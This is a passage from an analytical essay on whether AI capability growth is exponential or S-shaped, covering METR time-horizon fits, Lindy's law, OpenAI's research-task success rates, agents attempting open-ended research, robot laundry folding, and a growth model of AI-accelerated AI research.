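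Small errors in early data greatly change the estimated ceiling. On the middle path, exact readings at periods 0, 2 and 4 give a ceiling of 1,000. If the last reading is 5% too low, the calculated ceiling drops to 145. If it is 5% too high, no ceiling fits, because the readings then grow faster than exponentially. With readings at periods 0, 5 and 10, when the path is about halfway up, the same errors in the last reading give ceilings of about 900 and 1,110.

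Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis studied this problem in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), using some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Modis gives an example of the results in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). If the data cover about half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence. This is useful once a curve has reached its inflection point, but a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve or a hundredth of it.

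Fitting programs also generally set the ceiling too low, according to Modis, who by his own estimate had fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves to historical data. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, although within the error he expected.

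Modis adds that a forecaster needs a reason to expect an S-curve, for example that the thing being forecast multiplies while competing for a limited resource. Sales of a new product qualify because the number of possible buyers is limited. The length of task that an AI can complete has no obvious limit of this kind, though the chips and money used to increase it do.

### METR's exponential and its doubling time

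Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The R² was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the slope gave the doubling time of about seven months. A linear trend in the time horizon itself fitted worse, as did a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. They also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point lay far in the future.

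The close fit doesn't rule out a bend. The rise from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes is nearly 12 doublings. An S-curve that ended one doubling below the exponential would already be at its inflection point, but it would still look almost straight on a log-scale chart covering that range.

The doubling time also depends on which models the fit includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January, introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. It gave these doubling times:

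| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

In March METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' values by up to 20%, so the last figure probably overstates the speed of growth a little. Later reports usually give a doubling time of about four months.

Part of this speed-up may come from the tasks rather than from reasoning models. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a modest improvement can move a model quickly across that range. Fits starting in 2023 or 2024 include this range, because GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and o1 had one of about 40 minutes at the end of 2024. This effect can't explain fast growth among later models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do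 not challenge the exponential trend.

On a simple logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens from the start, but the doubling time of METR's time horizons has shortened. Anyone who proposes an S-curve for time horizons therefore has to explain why growth sped up first.

### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published a single S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons for the 15 models that had advanced the frontier, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They put the curve's inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

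They then split ability into two parts. Base ability comes from pretraining and related work, and reasoning ability comes from training models to think step by step. Their formula for the time horizon is

h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ1 and γ2 set the size of each contribution. For a model that doesn't reason, r is zero and the bracket equals 1. If b and r are both S-curves, the fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. In this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains in base ability were running out, and progress will level off unless something else then replaces reasoning.

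A theorem supports the idea that a product of S-curves can resemble an exponential for a while. It considers k technologies whose contributions multiply:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and the inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. Before time 0, all k factors grow exponentially, so their product grows like e^(kx). Each time a technology passes its inflection point, the growth rate drops by about 1, so with three technologies it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then almost to zero. After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

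The theorem is correct, but it describes growth that is nearly exponential at first and then slows in stages, so it doesn't produce the speed-up in METR's data. The model that Ge and colleagues fit can produce that speed-up, because in it reasoning has no effect until reasoning models exist and a growing effect afterward. In the theorem, by contrast, every technology holds the product down until that technology matures.

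Their paper compares five fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's estimates:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

If the horizons are in minutes, which fits the size of these numbers, the single S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18 minutes.

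### Why the better fit proves little

These errors use raw horizons, measured in minutes, so the longest ones dominate. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds 144 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-2's 2 seconds tenfold adds about 0.1. Which curve fits best therefore depends almost entirely on the six models released from December 2024 onwards, and the six years of growth that made METR's trend famous have almost no effect. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. This suits the data better because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length.

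The curves were also fitted to different targets. Only the single S-curve was fitted by minimising the error that the table uses to rank the curves. METR's exponential had a different target, and the two-part models had a third, the chance that each AI completes each task. The table shows how much this matters. The two-part model with exponentials can copy METR's exponential by setting the contribution of reasoning close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times larger than that of METR's exponential.

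A single S-curve would have had an advantage even on equal terms, because it has three adjustable numbers and an exponential has two. An exponential is the limiting case of a logistic curve as its ceiling rises to infinity, so the best logistic fit can never be worse than the best exponential fit to the same data. To find out whether the extra number captures a real pattern, researchers have to test both curves on models left out of the fit. Ge and colleagues had too few models to do this.

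They acknowledge most of these problems. They say the error comparison is not fair and that data alone can't rule out either shape, and they present a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. The first version was titled *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* The version for the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), but its abstract still says the goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

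The weaker claim was reasonable given the available data. METR's exponential had also been fitted to and judged on the same AI models, and many people had drawn stronger conclusions from its high R² than it could support.

### What later models did to the curves

The single S-curve reached its midpoint in June 2025, when the longest horizon was about 110 minutes, so it implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, the month the paper appeared. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

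The single S-curve was wrong within weeks. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is imperfect. But most of the new estimates for older models fell within the old error ranges, so the change can't account for a gap this large.

The two-part model hasn't failed as clearly. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. Both forecasts were too low in the spring. Starting from o3, a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for February and less than 7 for May. The forecast that base ability was past its steepest growth by late 2024 also looks doubtful, since OpenAI's pretraining losses fell much faster in 2026 than in the two years before.

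The new models' true distance above either curve is uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is above the ceiling implied by the single S-curve, but almost exactly on the old seven-month trend. The top is nearly four doublings higher. The result is therefore good evidence against a ceiling of three or four hours, but weak evidence that the exponential had steepened. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

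The range is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of its original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If too few tasks are hard enough for the model to usually fail, METR has to estimate the 50% point by extending the fitted curve beyond most of the data.

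Suppose a model completes 70% of 8-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length, its 50% horizon is about 14 hours. If they fall by 0.6, it is about 21 hours, and if they fall by 0.4, about 35. Results on shorter tasks help estimate the slope, but the horizon estimate still depends heavily on a handful of long tasks. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

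In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, the psychologist who had expected deep learning to stall, noted that the 16-hour figure requires only a 50% success rate and that the tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. His criticism of the headline figure also suggests a partial remedy. Since 80% horizons have been about four to six times shorter, METR can keep measuring them for longer before its tasks run out. They still cover only the kinds of task in the test, and the 80% curve can bend at a different time from the 50% curve.

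### METR's reports of November 2026

METR extended its scale later that year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

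This extends the record beyond July 2026, when the two-part model's forecast starts to flatten. Continued exponential growth on coding tasks is evidence against a plateau that summer, but one could still follow soon afterwards, because S-curves that bend at different dates look alike until they bend. The growth is also weak evidence about work that can't be checked quickly, where Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons.

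Timing several people on a task that takes weeks is expensive, so for longer tasks the scale has to rely more on experts' estimates of how long people would need. If experts overestimate the time the longest tasks take, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a separate report on progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the speed-up could be mild or dramatic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot refit the data.

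The estimate is ambiguous in the same way as an early S-curve, but in the opposite direction. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and then rises 30 in one year. The extra 15 points may be a one-time jump, or the index's pace may have doubled. Both explanations fit that year equally well. If nothing else changes, the total gain after a second year will be 45 points if it was a jump and 60 if the pace doubled.

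Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI) that a one-time step at Mythos fits METR's data on public models reasonably well. But Zvi argues that results from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-time step because they continue the steeper climb. Those results do favour a change of slope, but they cover only a few months.

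### Forecasters who expected the bend too early

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but he objects to people using this as a reason to expect one to flatten now.

Alexander gives two earlier examples. The United Nations repeatedly projected that countries' falling birth rates would soon level off, but they usually kept falling at about the same pace. In its yearly outlooks, the International Energy Agency repeatedly projected that new solar installations would stop growing, but they kept growing. Both organisations were right that the trend had to end, since birth rates can't fall below zero and the world needs only so much electricity, but knowing this didn't help them predict when. Alexander notes that South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off the year before he wrote, after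 many failed predictions that it would.

His examples show that experts can call a bend too early, but he picked them because the experts were wrong. One could just as easily list people who trusted a trend for too long, such as those who extrapolated chip clock speeds in 2004. To learn how often trends continue, one would have to choose trends without knowing how they ended. The hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues, in which extrapolation did fairly well, come closer to this, although their sample contained few technologies whose production had collapsed.

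Alexander says the best way to predict a bend is to understand what drives the trend. For example, knowing how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it lets someone forecast the end of an epidemic from its first weeks. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes a rule of thumb called Lindy's law.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the idea that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. One way to derive it is to assume that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the trend is a years old, its total length is a/u. It will last at least r more years if u is no greater than a/(a + r), so

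P(at least r more years) = a / (a + r)

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or about 22%.

The same formula gives a 50% chance at r = 7, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a small share of trends would last an enormously long time. The 90% range runs from about four months to 133 years. This accurately reflects how little we know, but it is too wide to help much with planning.

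The 22% depends on the choice of trend and distribution, and the law specifies neither. If the trend is the faster progress since 2024, it was about two years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance that it would end within two more years was 50%. The formula above describes a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, the chance for the seven-year trend rises from 22% to 40%, and the median time remaining falls to about three years. Alexander says he doesn't know what it means to assume a Pareto distribution for AI.

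We are also probably not looking at a random moment. People argue about a trend once it is dramatic enough to notice, which may happen at a particular stage. An S-curve in raw hours is most dramatic around its inflection point. This would make an early end more likely than the formula suggests, although nobody knows by how much.

The law also doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down when it changes. If METR is right about Anthropic, the old trend may have ended in late 2025 because progress sped up. The 22% includes speedups like that, so it is not the chance of a plateau.

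The time-horizon trend could also end because the tasks become too long to measure. Seven more years at a seven-month doubling time would take the horizon from 16 hours to about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of one person's work. At a four-month doubling time, it would reach nearly 17,000 years. METR could not time people on such tasks, so the measure would probably stop working long before it could show whether the exponential had continued.

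The main objection is that we know something about what drives AI progress. Growth in compute has to slow at some point, and forecasters can estimate when from chip production and company budgets, as Whitfill and colleagues did. Their forecast could easily be wrong, especially if better algorithms compensate for slower growth in compute, but it gives a cause and a date that people can check. Alexander would accept this kind of argument. He asks anyone who expects a plateau to model what drives progress or explain why Lindy's law should not be the default. People who expect the exponential to continue should have to meet the same demand, because seven years of past growth doesn't guarantee funding for the next data centre.

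## Real research work and tasks without a quick check

METR's newer tasks are longer and more open-ended than its old ones, but they are still test questions prepared in advance. Ordinary work is usually messier. As Lee points out, one task may depend on several others, its goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about how well it went. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work, so if AI progress is nearing a ceiling anywhere, this is a likely place.

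The best data come from AI companies, which have started to publish how often AI agents complete tasks from the companies' own researchers.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use every day. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would have taken a person.

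| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

Success rates on the shorter and longer tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points. On the logit scale, which allows for their different starting points, success on the longer tasks improved at least as fast, with the odds rising 3.6-fold compared with 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks.

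At that pace the two groups would gain 1.8 and 2.2 logit units a year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose about as quickly in 2025, while those on ARC-AGI-2 rose more than twice as fast. So the agents' results on real research tasks improved, but more slowly than scores on puzzles that suit reinforcement learning. Figures for two dates can't show whether the improvement was speeding up or slowing down.

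These numbers depend on how OpenAI measures success. Its earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), described the method used from January to July. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method in November, but if it still leaves those tasks out, the numbers provide little evidence about work without a quick check, where outcomes are most often uncertain.

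The classifier may also have missed mistakes in work that looked finished, which would make the success rates too high. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI found that such work could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

Agents can still be useful on tasks they can't complete alone. In the September data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also highlights this finding. A researcher who steps in occasionally can therefore get more from agents than the unaided rate of 35% suggests.

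### Differences between kinds of work

The averages combine very different success rates. The November report and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about it, give these figures:

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
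| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference means running a finished model to answer users, and serving means delivering those answers to many users at once. Across broader categories, TechRadar reports success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

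This ranking partly reflects how easy the results are to check. A crashed training run is easy to spot, whereas a training environment can run perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. But ease of checking doesn't explain why inference code comes last, because a computer can measure whether new code gives the right answers and how fast it runs. Perhaps inference code ranks last because it has to fit into a large existing system that an agent doesn't know well. A task that is easy to check is easier to train for, but today's agents may still be unable to do it.

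These differences also make the rise in the averages harder to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they give agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference tasks, the rates above produce an average success rate of 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the average rises to 63% even though the agents are no better. That increase equals nearly half of the gain on two-to-four-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement.

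We can't tell which way this biases the result. The September report found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates. That growth would make the improvement look larger than it was. The report also found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length accounts for the extra hours but not for vagueness, which makes a three-hour task harder. If researchers became more ambitious as the agents improved, the figures understate the improvement.

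Researchers also ran far more agents. Infobae reports that each researcher used 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. If several agents worked on the same task, some of the gain came from the extra agent time. OpenAI could separate this from improvements in the models by giving each new model the same past tasks with the same budget.

### Ramez Naam's reading

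The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks of about 9 minutes. Google DeepMind published its figures with its Gemini Argon model in a chart much like OpenAI's, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

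Naam compares these horizons with ones extrapolated from benchmarks, applying the rule of thumb of five Epoch Capabilities Index points per doubling to the companies' recent models. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than the real ones. He blames the gap mainly on selection. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours clear-cut work.

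The 33-fold gap sounds less dramatic when expressed as a time lag, using horizons that METR actually measured. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. On Naam's estimate, OpenAI's agents were less reliable on real work in October 2026 than GPT-5 had been on METR's tasks in August 2025, a lag of more than a year.

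Part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure the length of a task. METR mostly timed skilled people who were not specialists in the problem, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI estimates lengths instead of timing people, and it is unclear whether its estimates are for an outsider or one of its own researchers. If they are for its researchers, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take one of METR's testers 2 hours 40 minutes. Naam's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's tasks, so this could account for most of the gap with that measured value. The 33-fold gap with the extrapolated value would shrink to about threefold.

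### Why the 80% threshold is harsher

A rough calculation, which is not Naam's, applies METR's equation to OpenAI's two published success rates. It uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. In October, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.46 each time task length doubled. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires 1.39 more units of log-odds, so tasks would have to be about eight times shorter. The resulting horizons are 2.2 hours at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%.

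The threshold also changes the apparent speed of progress. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so it grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. Someone using that threshold could reasonably say that AI is improving at real work about as fast as on the benchmarks. But the 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16. Naam, who had more of OpenAI's data, likewise finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend.

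However, the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours because it lies much closer to the data. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck, especially since his figure includes an adjustment that this calculation leaves out.

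Naam adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. These problems matter little at a 50% success rate but a great deal at 80%, because even a perfect agent would only just reach 80% if a fifth of all tasks were impossible. The next table repeats the rough calculation, counting only the tasks that somebody could have completed.

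| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.3 times |

Naam says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. The table supports his conclusion that real work is far behind, since even 44 minutes is far below nine hours. It gives less support to his claim that the gap is widening, because the growth rate depends heavily on how many tasks were impossible. A fixed share of failures unrelated to the agents' ability could explain both the low level and the widening gap, because it would hold the 80% horizon down more and more as the agents improved.

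A constant gap only delays progress. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take nearly three years at a seven-month doubling time and 20 months at a four-month one. Kwa and colleagues argued in 2025 that even if their time horizons were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A gap that keeps widening would undermine that forecast.

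Naam had already questioned whether AI research by AI will set off a rapid feedback loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). His November estimates are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how long agents can work reliably inside AI companies. They are weaker evidence about the shape of progress, because the useful series is short and covers only one company.

### Open-ended research

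Most of the tasks OpenAI measured are pieces of a project that a person has already planned. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could run a whole project. They describe the July 2026 study in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main questions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars for model use and computing to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

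The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. To find out why, the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half the model budget unspent, even though the instructions encouraged the agents to use it.

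The work was hard to check, and the agents also had trouble acting on criticism. They used AI tools to review their drafts, and these reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of doing better experiments. A better automatic judge might therefore help less than expected, unless training also teaches agents to respond to criticism by trying something else.

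Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team was also already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team tried to counter this by recruiting collaborators with other views, some of whom still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just stuck to their early choices.

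The harness may also have contributed to the failure. A reader of the essay objected that planning, budgeting and deciding when to stop depend partly on this software around the model. The objection is worth taking seriously because the harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions gave similar results, so the failure was at least not limited to one company's model.

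The study can't show whether open-ended research is a lasting bottleneck, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly. They also cite Amdahl's law to explain why such a bottleneck would matter.

There is one hint that AI is starting to contribute to research ideas at OpenAI. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all of the core ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea for both models, according to Infobae.

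These are a few people's recollections of two models released less than three months apart, and it is hard to say who first had an idea that came up in conversation. OpenAI's researchers also told the company that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas deserve a test. One of them said he still had that advantage but had no confidence it would last.

### Learning on the job

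Today's language models mostly don't become more useful over months of work, as a new employee does by making mistakes and learning how the organisation works. Training sets a model's parameters, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. During a task, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the limited text it can take in at once, but the next session starts without it. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* compares this to a consultant you can hire only once. Each new consultant can read what the previous ones wrote, then does a limited amount of work before another takes over.

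Specialists were ten times faster than METR's testers, partly because they already knew the problem. An agent without lasting memory has to rebuild much of that knowledge for every task, and the gap gives an idea of how much time this can add.

The obvious solution is to keep training the model on its own work, which researchers call continual learning. This is difficult because a neural network trained only on new material tends to lose older skills, and because there is no quick way to check whether a month's decisions were good.

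Developers have so far relied mainly on notes. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI has added experimental support for Codex to keep notes from one context window to the next and to search earlier work. Notes work well for facts, such as where a file is or which experiment failed, but less well for skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down.

METR's 50% horizon comes closest to a measurement over time. It rose from about 2 hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so agents can clearly keep track of much longer tasks than they could a year earlier. But each METR task starts from scratch, so the horizon doesn't measure whether an agent does its fiftieth task for a team better than its first.

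There is too little evidence to show a trend in continual learning itself. A direct test would give one agent a long series of related tasks from a single project, and give each of those tasks to a fresh copy of the agent. If the first agent did increasingly better than the fresh copies as the series went on, it would be learning on the job. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether that ability was improving.

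Continual learning may also matter less than it seems. If context windows and notes keep improving, an agent may be able to reread a project's whole history at the start of every session. That would remove much of the bottleneck without changing how models learn, although each rereading would cost money.

### Robots that handle objects

Robots still have trouble with the movements that Moravec called easy for a one-year-old. Folding a shirt is hard, for example, because the shirt can lie in countless positions, parts of it are hidden, and it changes shape whenever the robot touches it. The internet has a huge amount of text but very little data on the forces and movements needed for folding, so developers have to collect most of that data themselves.

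Practice is slow too. One training step in ScaleRL's standard recipe used 768 attempts. A single robot would need more than 25 hours to fold that many shirts at two minutes each, and someone might have to reset the table after a failure. Simulated robots can practise much faster, but cloth is hard to simulate accurately.

*Import AI 466* (Clark, July 2026) described robots that folded nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate. They completed 778 folds, which implies about seven failures. The developers attribute this mainly to a stronger pretrained model, which lets a small amount of new data improve the robots' work in unfamiliar places as well. They say the model can learn a new behaviour from one demonstration. Further training then focuses on the mistakes the robots make and how the robots recover.

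That is impressive for a task that was long a standard example of what robots couldn't do, but it isn't enough for unattended work. A robot folding 500 garments a day at this rate would fail four or five times, and reaching 99.9% would mean removing about eight out of nine of the remaining failures. Clark notes that the difficult cases appear only after a robot has run repeatedly in the real world. Finding a fault that occurs once in a thousand folds takes a thousand folds on average, so each further improvement in reliability requires more robot time.

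An earlier result points in the same direction. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that training robots on their own attempts and on human corrections had roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks and more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour. Laundry was among the tasks it tested.

These two results don't form a trend, because they come from different robots, garments and definitions of success, and the developers chose which tasks to report. They are still evidence against the idea that robots are stuck, since clear gains followed once developers applied pretraining and learning from experience. Measuring how fast robots are improving would require testing each year's best robots on the same household tasks, in homes the developers had never seen.

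## AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike a system that gets better at folding laundry, a system that gets better at AI research can help build its own successor, so each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both yield smaller gains for each extra unit of compute. If anything makes progress accelerate despite these diminishing returns, it will probably be this feedback loop.

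### A model of the loop

Economists describe the loop with a short formula. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Then

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. It is usually below 1, because research teams duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

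When people do all the research, E depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, E grows in proportion to A, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In each of the invented cases below, the first doubling takes 12 months.

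| Case | λ | β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ above β | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months |
| λ equal to β | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12 months | 12 months |
| λ below β | 0.2 | 0.4 | 13.8 months | 42 months |
| First case, but short of chips for experiments | 0.6, halved to 0.3 | 0.4 | 12.9 months | 22 months |

The last row shows how a shortage of compute weakens the loop. Researchers have to test their ideas, so research effort combines labour with compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, effort is proportional to the square root of their product. If AI multiplies labour but the number of chips stays the same, effort grows only with the square root of A. That halves λ, and a loop that would have sped up slows down instead. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, even unlimited labour raises effort only to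 a fixed maximum.

In the first row, the doubling times shorten so fast that the formula reaches infinity in under eight years. That result is impossible, and it appears only because the formula has no limit on what software can get from a given set of chips. Progress that speeds itself up for several years could still level off, forming a very steep S-curve.

A faster pace doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Suppose AI makes research effort ten times larger than it would have been and then stops adding to it. Progress speeds up at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth drifts back to its old rate. If λ equals β, the software ends up ten times better than on the old path but improves no faster than before. Progress can also speed up for a few years even if λ is below β, because effort can grow faster than A while AI is still taking over research tasks from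 people.

### What past progress says about λ and β

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β, equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software quality doubles twice a year and the number of researchers doubles once a year, the ratio is 2 and the loop would speed up.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For language models, the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months, but that figure includes cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Forethought uses a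 halving time of six months for both. It finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which implies a ratio above 1. If so, AI that fully automated AI research might produce much better AI within months, on the same chips.

The result depends heavily on what counts as effort, because counting only researchers attributes to them gains that came partly from more chips. Suppose that, in the example above, compute for experiments also doubled twice a year and mattered as much as labour. Effort would then have doubled 1.5 times a year, and λ/β would fall from 2 to 1.33. Labour accounts for only half of that exponent, so with a fixed number of chips the loop's ratio would be 0.67 and the loop would slow down.

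Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. This would restore some of the feedback loop's strength, but how much depends on whether small experiments predict what works in large models.

A survey of algorithms outside AI, which Forethought also cites, gives some reason to expect a ceiling. Over several decades, close to half the algorithm families in the survey barely became more efficient on large datasets, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in under a year on average. Language models have so far improved at rates like the fast group's, but the survey shows software progress can be close to zero for a long time.

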